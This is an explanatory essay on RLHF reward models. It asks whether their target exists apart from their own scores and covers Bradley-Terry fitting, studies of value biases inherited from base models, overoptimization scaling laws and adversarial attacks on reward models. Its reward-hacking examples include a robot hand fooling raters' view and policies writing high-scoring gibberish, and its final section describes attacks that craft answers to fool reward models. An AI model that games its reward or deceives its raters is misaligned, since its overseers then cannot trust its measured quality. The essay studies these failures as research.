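# Whether a reward model's target can be defined independently of its own ratings

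## What a reward model is, and what its target could be

A reward model is a learned model that scores answers or actions, and engineers use its scores to train a second model, called the policy. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When the reward model has learned from people's judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) described RLHF as the central method for finetuning large language models, and named GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it.

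The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularised the modern version, gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write that goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, but a person watching two attempts could probably pick the better one.

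Since nobody has written the goal down, it is also unclear what the scores measure. A rating is the score or preference that a reward model or judge gives. It should track a target, such as the correctness of an answer or what people would prefer on reflection. If nobody can state the target without referring to the ratings, it is hard to explain how a rating could be wrong.

### From comparisons to a training signal

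Training a reward model starts with comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of one- to two-second film clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and raters took three to five seconds on average to judge each pair. They could call two clips equal or decline to compare them, and declined pairs were left out of the data. In some domains people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores. The raters did not need any skill at the task, and about an hour of their comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

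The rater can be a person or a language model. A language model used this way, called a model judge, receives judging instructions, the prompt and both answers, and returns a verdict. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, links the rise of model judges to the cost of human data. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert says that a typical contract for such data runs to about $500,000 and that buyers throw out much of the first batches.

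Next, engineers train a network on the verdicts. They usually take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Training adjusts the network until the chosen answers tend to score above the rejected ones.

Finally, the policy trains on the network's scores. The network replaces the raters at this stage because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch all of it would cost far too much. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and only the network scored the rest.

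### What the comparisons settle

The formula that links scores to verdicts comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B has the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that raters will prefer A 73% of the time, since $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 0.73$. During fitting, each comparison carries a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The fitted scores are those that minimize the total penalty. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the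 other.

Adding 5 to both scores does not change the prediction. With 7 and 6 the formula gives 1,096.6 divided by 1,500.1, which is still 0.73. The penalties are also the same, so no number of comparisons could show that 7 and 6 are right and 2 and 1 are wrong. (Doubling the scores to 4 and 2 does change the prediction, to 88%.) The data therefore determine the differences between scores but not their overall level. A convention, such as making all the scores sum to zero, can set the level, but according to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) this works only if the comparisons link all the items together. Answers to different prompts are normally never compared. Strictly, then, a different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without affecting the fit to the data, so a 7 on one question and a 4 on another do not show that the first answer is better.

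Engineers therefore pick a zero point themselves. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that the example answers its labelers had written averaged zero (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

Even the differences between scores measure only how reliably raters choose one answer over another, not how much better it is. A small improvement that everybody notices can produce a larger difference than a big one that half the raters miss. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always see a value of 1 in actions of type A. In actions of type B, they see a value of 10 in 40% of cases, and overlook it and see 0 in the other 60%. Type A wins most of the comparisons and so gets the higher score, although the values raters see in type B average 4.

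### Three candidates for the target

The target could be the labels themselves, meaning the verdicts that raters gave or would give. A reward model is then right when it predicts those verdicts. This is easy to test, since engineers can hold back some comparisons and count how many the model gets right. But a survey by Casper and colleagues cites three large projects in which labelers agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time, so for many pairs the label depends on who rated them. Raters also make mistakes they would admit to. In another study cited in the survey, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. If the labels are the target, those summaries were as good as the raters judged them to be, despite the errors they missed.

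It is more natural to treat the labels as evidence of the answer's quality. The standard mathematics of RLHF is already based on this view, with each label treated as a noisy reading of a hidden reward function that fits the person's desires. Sometimes an experimenter knows the hidden function. In their Atari tests, Christiano and colleagues hid the game's reward from the policy, trained it on comparisons alone, and then measured how much of that reward it had earned. Without this measure, which was separate from the raters, they could not have found that on some tasks the policy trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the real reward. This may have happened because people gave more useful guidance along the way.

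A poem about a goldfish, Lambert's example, has no hidden game score. Its quality would have to mean something like what readers would prefer on reflection. That is much easier to state than to observe, and it may have no single answer, because readers differ and their preferences shift with context and framing. Casper and colleagues argue that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and they count this among the method's fundamental limits.

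The remaining candidate for the target is whatever the reward model scores highly. Few people would choose it outright, but training the policy pushes this score up, and a chart of rising reward during training measures only the score.

If a reward model's target is defined by its own ratings, none of those ratings can be wrong. Suppose the model gives a score of 2 to the answer "7 × 8 = 54" and a score of 1 to "7 × 8 = 56". This is a mistake if the target is correctness, and also if the target is the raters' labels, provided the raters knew the right answer. But if "good" means "rated highly by this model", 54 is the better answer because it has the higher score. If the scores were swapped, 56 would be the better answer for the same reason.

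Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about a person who names a private sensation and has only their present impression to judge whether they are using the name correctly. In that position, he wrote, "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", so we cannot talk about correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* interprets this to mean that a statement can be true or false only if its meaning and its truth have separate sources. A reward model whose scores both define "good" and decide which answers are good fails that requirement.

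The emptiness also shows in the arithmetic of fitting. Let the model label its own pairs, choosing A with the probability $p$ that it already predicts. If it predicted $q$ instead, its expected penalty would be

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. The model is already at the optimum. So is a model with the opposite scores, if it labels its own pairs too, and fitting has nothing to correct in either. Some mistakes do survive under this definition. A policy can fall short of a high score, and a person can guess a score wrongly. But retraining the reward model could never count as fixing it, since a new model would bring a new meaning of "good".

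### Which explains which

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Both speakers accept that holiness and the gods' love go together, so the question is which explains the other. The same question would arise for a reward model whose scores matched the quality of every answer. The model might have given high scores because the answers were good, or the answers might have counted as good because the model scored them highly. The scores could have failed to match quality only in the first case.

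On an intermediate position, people's responses help define a concept, but a response can still be wrong. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, uses colour as an example. A thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. A red wall can still look brown at dusk, and whoever calls it brown is wrong. The definition has content because we can specify normal conditions independently. Defining them as "whatever conditions make people see colours correctly" would make it circular.

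The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out the philosopher Crispin Wright's account of what such conditions must be. For colour, he requires an attentive observer with normal eyesight and the light of a cloudy summer noon, outdoors and out of shadow. The conditions must not presuppose any fact about the object's colour. On his account, shape differs from colour because measuring a surface's sides and angles overrules people's judgments by eye of whether it is square, so those judgments track the shape but do not determine it.

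Applied to answers, this allows a definition such as "a good explanation is one that most competent readers would prefer after an hour spent checking it". A label that a tired rater gave in four seconds can be wrong by this definition, even though the definition mentions preferences. Defining a good explanation as "the one that readers prefer when they judge well" would be empty. Even a definition in terms of a reward model's own scores leaves a little room for error if it adds conditions, for instance that the answer be in English and under 500 words. Scores could then be wrong for answers outside those limits, but still not for answers within them. Sums are more like shapes. Plato has Socrates remark that people settle disagreements about numbers by arithmetic and about weights by weighing, but go on quarrelling about the just and the good.

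### Three ways a target can depend on ratings

Dependence in definition means that the target is stated in terms of the model's own ratings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule for scoring is whatever the scorer decides. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* discusses how he contrasts this game with the work of judges, who have some discretion but less than this scorer. Spectators of Hart's game cannot sensibly say that the scorer missed a goal, as they could in an ordinary match even if the scorer's ruling is final.

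With dependence in measurement, the target is stated separately, but all the evidence about it comes from the same model or a similar one. Suppose a man doubts his bathroom scale and checks it by stepping on it again. His weight does not depend on the scale, but if the reading is wrong, this check will not reveal the error. Human feedback can have the same problem. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually judge a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they approve of the results. Since human approval was also the training signal, failures in training and failures in evaluation tend to coincide. A second scale of a different make would help the man, but a second measurement would not help the players of scorer's discretion, because their game has no true score to measure.

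Dependence in training arises when the trained system's behaviour changes the ratings or the target that it later trains on. For example, if a radio station chooses its songs by listener poll, playing a song often makes it familiar, which wins it more votes and therefore more play. In RLHF, the policy produces the answers that raters compare, so it shapes the data for the next reward model. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in those data and features that it underrates disappear, leaving raters few alternatives with which to correct the error. Casper and colleagues describe this danger, but the loop can also help. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

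### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that misses what the designers wanted the score to track. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object itself, and the raters could not tell the difference because they saw only flat images of a three-dimensional scene. A reward model that predicted their approval was therefore predicting the labels correctly. The result counts as a hack because the target was grasping, but it would be a success if the labels were the target.

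With language models, the scores can drift away from the labels as well. Policies often learn to write nonsense that the reward model scores highly when their training includes no penalty for moving away from the model they started as. The InstructGPT team added such a penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word). Raters would immediately reject the nonsense, so it is a failure whether the target is the labels or the quality they are meant to reflect, but it would count as good writing if the target were the reward model's own scores.

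## Reading a reward model's values from its scores: the Oxford word studies

A finished reward model can score any answer, so one way to find out what it values is to score many answers and see which rank highest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten reward models, using every one-token answer in their vocabularies. (Brian Christian of Oxford is not the Paul Christiano of the Atari experiments.) Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, sorted such answers using word lists from psychology and traced differences between the reward models to the language models they were built from.

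### Scoring every one-token answer

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which include words in many languages, word fragments, scraps of code, emoji and blank spaces. Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000. Developers make a reward model from an existing language model, called its base model. Of the ten reward models in the 2025 study, six had a Llama 3 base and four had a Gemma 2 base. All ten ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models.

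The researchers used a method called exhaustive token search. They had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then sorted the results. Because they tested every token, the top result is the highest-scoring one-token answer. The same search over two-token answers would mean scoring about 16 billion answers for a Llama-based model.

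The researchers compared ranks because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. The average score, for example, was about −30 for one Gemma-based model and about +17 for one Llama-based model.

When scoring words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a small Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest, closely followed by "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. A small Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first, and "opportunity" and "discovery" also scored high. Its lowest scores went mostly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse", but "homosexuals" was second from the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear too often in the rejected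 answers of safety training data.

In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues describe the "Love" and "Freedom" models as trained on the same preference data. But the developer's notes on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, list one dataset for the first stage of the Gemma-based model's training and another for the Llama-based model. The datasets may overlap, but comparing these two models alone cannot show that the base model caused the difference between them.

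The other eight models add some evidence. For each of the 45 possible pairs of models, the researchers measured how closely the two rankings agreed, then tested how well a shared base model predicted that agreement. A shared base model alone explained about 27% of the variance. When they added the developer, model size and leaderboard position to the regression, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of that effect. But leaderboard position and base model are closely linked in this sample. Three of the four Gemma-based models ranked second, third and fifth, while all six Llama-based models ranked between tenth and twentieth. Ten models are too few to separate the two explanations, so the 27% is only a reason to run a controlled experiment.

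### Word lists made by psychologists

Anyone who sees warmth in "love, wonder, hope" and individualism in "freedom, opportunity, discovery" might be choosing the description to fit the words that caught their eye. For the follow-up, the researchers used word lists that psychologists had already compiled for studying human language.

One list covers the "Big Two", agency and communion. Agency words concern a person's own goals, such as "success", "ability" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The list builds on research into recommendation letters, which tended to describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. The other list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists validate such lists by checking whether conclusions drawn from them agree with experiments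 or with people's descriptions of themselves. The Oxford team still had to use some judgment, because the agency and communion list contains stems like "win\*". They completed these by hand, since a computer would have counted "winter" as an agency word.

They also tested 27 versions of the "greatest thing ever" prompt, made by combining three adjectives, three superlatives and three ways of asking for a single word. Another 27 prompts asked for the worst thing. For each model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words in each category.

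Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 in Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Two bell-shaped distributions with a *d* of 0.4 overlap heavily, and a random draw from the higher one is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

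It is also relative. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Communion words outnumbered agency words in both groups, so it would be wrong to summarize the result as Llama-based models valuing freedom over love.

The results for the moral foundations were less consistent. For positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and care, loyalty and sanctity words lower. For negative prompts, only the difference for care words reversed as expected. The Llama-based models ranked authority words higher whether the question was about the greatest thing or the worst. A high rank can hardly signal approval in both cases, so it must partly reflect something else, such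 as how easily a word works as an answer to any question of this form.

Still, the scores could have disproved the claim that Llama-based reward models rank agency words higher than Gemma-based ones do, because psychologists defined "agency word" without consulting any reward model. The word lists provide categories for describing a model's preferences that don't depend on its scores, but researchers have to look at the scores to find out what those preferences are. The resulting description covers what the models score highly and leaves open what they ought to score highly.

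Showing that a reward model's score is wrong requires evidence from outside the model. The 2025 study used data from EloEverything, a website where about 12,500 volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The correlation between the human ranking and a reward model's ranking averaged 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two reward models. Out of some 7,500 items, the volunteers ranked "Universe" first and "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked them around 320th and 6,600th. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question from the models, though a gap of more than 6,000 places is hard to attribute to the pictures. Because the volunteers' ranking came from outside the models, it could conflict with their scores, whether or not one accepts it as the truth about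 greatness.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used public opinion surveys in a similar way. Elle had seven reward models score each possible answer to a survey question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was fairly consistent between models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Elle also points out that such questions have no correct answers, so the comparison shows only whose opinions the scores resemble.

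### The reward between two language models

If reward models get these leanings from their base models, the leanings should be visible before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. They found the same pattern as in the reward models, and it also appeared in versions that had been trained only to predict ordinary text (pretraining).

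They then described the difference between the two language models as a reward in its own right. The idea comes from the mathematics of RLHF. Suppose a policy starts as model $\pi_1$ and trains on a reward $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from its starting point. If training works perfectly, the result is a model $\pi_2$ that gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

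$$\pi_2(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y)=c(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it does not affect their order. The remaining term is a log ratio, so the implicit reward is high for answers that the second model gives more often than the first does.

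Under mild conditions the formula works for any two models, including models trained by different companies. Nobody made Llama by training Gemma on a reward, but we can still calculate the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 60%. With $\beta=1$ and the constant set aside, the implicit reward for "Freedom" is the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.79.

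In practice, the plain log ratio ranks absurd answers highest. If Gemma gives a fragment of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9, far above the 1.79 for "Freedom", although neither model would ever produce the fragment. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scores 0.35 × 1.79, or about 0.63, and the fragment scores almost zero.

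They tested this weighted score on a case where they knew the answer. They trained a copy of Gemma to reply to such prompts with ten words from the authority list, including "obedience", "duty" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. When the prompt used the training format, those words were the ten highest-scoring tokens.

"Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens when the score was applied to the small Gemma and Llama models, with Gemma as the starting point. "Love" ranked second from last, above only a pair of asterisks used for bold type. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size. The difference therefore holds across both model families, but all 21 comparisons used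 the same question, so they don't show how far it extends to other questions.

This reward is defined so that Llama is the ideal result of training Gemma on it. The reward can be described in ordinary words, as the researchers did with "Freedom" and "Love", but it has no target separate from its own scores, so those scores cannot be wrong.

### Identical labels, different scores

For the controlled experiment, the researchers trained their own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma models, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection. Others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 training steps, the researchers saved a copy of the model and used it to score its whole vocabulary again.

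In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies as scores rose for agency words in the Gemma-based model and for communion words in the Llama-based model. It then stabilised with more than half of the training left, and never closed. The choice of collection made little difference, but quantity mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap substantially. Both models were trained on the same labels, so the base model must account for the remaining gap.

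The contents of the Skywork pairs make this less surprising. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of an early version with about 82,000 pairs, over a third of which were maths problems. A label marking one solution to an equation as better than another contains no information about how to rank love and freedom, so a model trained on it must rank those words using whatever it learned in pretraining. Both reward models may be equally right if the target is the labels, since no label determines the ranking. But if the target is what people would prefer on reflection, at least one of the two rankings may be wrong, and we couldn't tell which from the labels.

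Most of these labels came from a reward model called ArmoRM, which chose the preferred answer in about 59,500 of the pairs. People judged only about 14,000. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 and is one of the ten models in the Oxford studies. A new model that matched the labels perfectly would therefore mostly be matching another reward model's ratings. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above answers from much larger ones. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the small model's answers before selecting pairs. That correction relied on the belief that stronger models usually write better answers, which did not come from ArmoRM's scores.

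More data does not always close the gap. In the follow-up, a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers used an unusual method, which Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. These models keep the part of the base model that predicts text, which ordinary reward models drop, and some of their training is meant to preserve the ability to write. This may well preserve the base model's leanings too, so these two models are weak evidence about what 630,000 pairs would do under ordinary training.

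The researchers trained a third base model, Qwen, in the same way as their own Llama and Gemma models, and it favoured communion words even more than Gemma did. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during training on the Skywork pairs and was still there after 106,000 pairs from the other collection. The figure of 100,000 therefore applies to one pair of small base models and two dimensions of value, not to base models in general.

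### Longer answers, other models, other questions

People seldom ask a chatbot for a one-word answer, and a reward model that gives a high score to the single token "Freedom" does not necessarily give high scores to essays about freedom. The 2025 study searched for high-scoring longer answers with an algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time. The answers it found had similar themes but were often ungrammatical strings that no policy would normally produce.

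Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence on normal text in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the sample of text. Then they trained reward models from all five on the same human labels. The reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons differed by no more than about a percentage point. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 summaries or chatbot replies, they gave the top score to different ones more than half the time. So identical labels did not produce a single ranking of full-length answers either, even though the models shared a company, design and source of training text. The experiment did not measure agency or communion, so it supports the general point about labels but not the particular one about Llama and Gemma.

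The narrow choice of base models reflects what developers were using. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models were the base for half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the base model also influences policies. They trained Llama and Qwen models with two feedback datasets and two training methods, then measured how the models balanced honesty against kindness when, for instance, commenting on a friend's bad cake. The base model had a more lasting effect on that balance than either the dataset or the method.

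Newer reward models train on far more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used 26 million curated pairs, about 260 times the amount that reduced the gap in the Oxford runs. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from this series, which share a training procedure but not a base model. The test used questions that each model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. With the suggestion added, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model favoured the wrong answer 24% of the time, and the Llama-based model of the same size 31% of the time. A smaller Qwen-based model reached 43%, so size also matters. Because the questions had known answers, these were errors and not just differences between the models. The test does not show whether 26 million pairs also close the gap between "Love" and "Freedom".

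The prompts' narrow subject is a bigger concern than their wording. The 54 prompts gave consistent results for agency and communion, but all of them asked for the best or worst thing there is. Even within that narrow range, the scores reflected more than value. In the 2025 study, "best" and "worst" did not produce opposite rankings, and "sonder", "depends" and "impossible" scored well as answers to both. More common words also tended to score higher, in some models even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. "Love" may owe part of its high score to being a common word.

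## Using a second reward model as the truth: overoptimization experiments

Checking a reward model against people's own rankings, as the Oxford team did with EloEverything, would take a huge number of human judgments if repeated throughout a training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a second reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then tracked a policy's gold score while optimising the policy against one of the smaller models.

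The experiments were meant to measure overoptimization, which means continuing to raise a score after the answers have stopped improving. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy has become better at earning a high score from the reward model, but that score no longer reflects what users want.

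### A gold model and its proxies

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Each proxy was trained to predict the gold model's preferences, just as an ordinary reward model is trained to predict people's.

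The researchers then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, so the policy does not change. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on the proxy's scores. Neither method used the gold score.

To plot the results, they needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the answers from those of the starting policy. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and took its square root as the distance $d$:

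$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the optimised policy, and the average is over answers $y$ from $\pi$. If the starting policy gave an answer 1% of the time and the optimised policy always gives it, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6, and $d$ is about 2.1. For best-of-*n* sampling the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4.

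### The two curves

With zero set at the starting policy's average score, the gold score $R$ followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it later bends down.

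Take the first curve with the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The gold score is 1.6 at $d=2$ and peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$. It is back to 1.6 at $d=8$ and reaches zero at $d=10$, where the answers are no better than before optimisation. Beyond that they are worse, although the proxy's score may still be rising. For the second curve, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ would put the peak at about $d=2.7$ and the return to zero at about 7.4. (The second formula cannot hold very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.)

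Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt. When they then tested it with up to 60,000, it predicted the gold scores well. Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same improvement, so a given $d$ does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of the researchers said they used KL mostly because earlier work had.

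More recent work asks how much the data can buy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They derived a law in which the achievable gold gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The reasoning starts from a simple fact about random draws: the best of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, they cannot help anyone find an answer much better than the best of that many draws. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as the experiments did, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely, though plain $\log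 M$ fitted almost as well in some settings. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Why the gold score can fall

Suppose a proxy's score equals the gold score plus random noise. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score then partly selects for high noise. If the gold scores and the noise both follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will be, on average, 1 point above average on the gold model. The gain is half what the proxy's score suggests, but a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that noise of this kind could not explain the decline.

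They blamed overoptimization mainly on answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, a proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, without limit. A policy trained on it will eventually write answers so long that the extra length no longer helps, but the proxy's training data contain no examples showing this.

However, a flawed proxy doesn't always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the answers perfectly, so best-of-*n* sampling can't make them worse on average. A proxy's errors do damage when they favour the answers that optimisation selects.

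### How a reward model becomes the truth

In these experiments, researchers can measure how wrong a proxy is. The gold model existed before the proxies did, and retraining a proxy does not change which answers count as good. In that sense, the target is independent of the ratings under test. But "good" still means "rated highly by the gold model", so by this standard the gold model itself cannot be wrong. If it overrates confident answers, a proxy that learns to overrate them too counts as correct.

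Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment captures only how a policy exploits differences between the proxy and the labels. A policy can also exploit differences between the labels and what people want.

A gold model can be a poor measure of quality and still serve its purpose in an experiment. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) created ten reward models by randomly reversing different shares of the labels in a training set, then used each one as the gold model for the other nine. The experiment therefore treated models trained on deliberately corrupted labels as the truth. This was reasonable because the question was whether a proxy's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it, and answering that requires only a fixed standard. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-*n* sampling and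 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, help explain why accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as the "ground truth reward", is not enough. A model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 can have the order exactly right, but the differences are so small that the policy learns very slowly from them. They proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. In their experiments, when they squeezed the ground-truth scores closer together without changing their order, the scores became a worse training signal than several less accurate proxies. But for best-of-*n* sampling, where only the order matters, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

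The theory treats the ground truth as an unknown function that reflects what people want, but the main experiments use ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled most of the Skywork pairs. If ArmoRM has the bias that Liu and colleagues suspected, a proxy without that bias would have scored lower on accuracy in these experiments. But the finding about small score differences does not depend on which responses ArmoRM scores highly, and Razin and colleagues obtained similar results with another reward model as the ground truth.

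### When the gold model becomes the target of an attack

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a gold standard to define a successful attack. An attack on a reward model $R$ succeeds if it produces two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, such that

$$R(y_1)>R(y_2)\quad\text{while}\quad R_{\text{gold}}(y_1)<R_{\text{gold}}(y_2)$$

One way to attack a reward model is to train a policy to write answers that score high on that model and low on a second reward model. In a simulated setting, with Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model, whose ratings are treated as the truth, every such attack on the test prompts succeeded.

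They then attacked three leading reward models, and one of them was the same Nvidia model. It turned out to give high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle. (Aouad and colleagues used a related model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as their gold standard.) With the former gold model now under suspicion, something else had to decide which answers were really worse. Bukharin and colleagues tried four human annotators and two language models. The share of attacks that succeeded depended on who was judging:

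| Reward model under attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The annotators saw only 50 samples per method, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the 24% is too far from the others to dismiss for that reason. In that case, Llama 405B was judging a reward model whose base model belongs to its own family. It came close to the human figures for the other two reward models. Shared blind spots would explain this pattern, but the experiment did not test for them. Bukharin and colleagues warn that model judges may be fooled by the same answers that fool the reward models.

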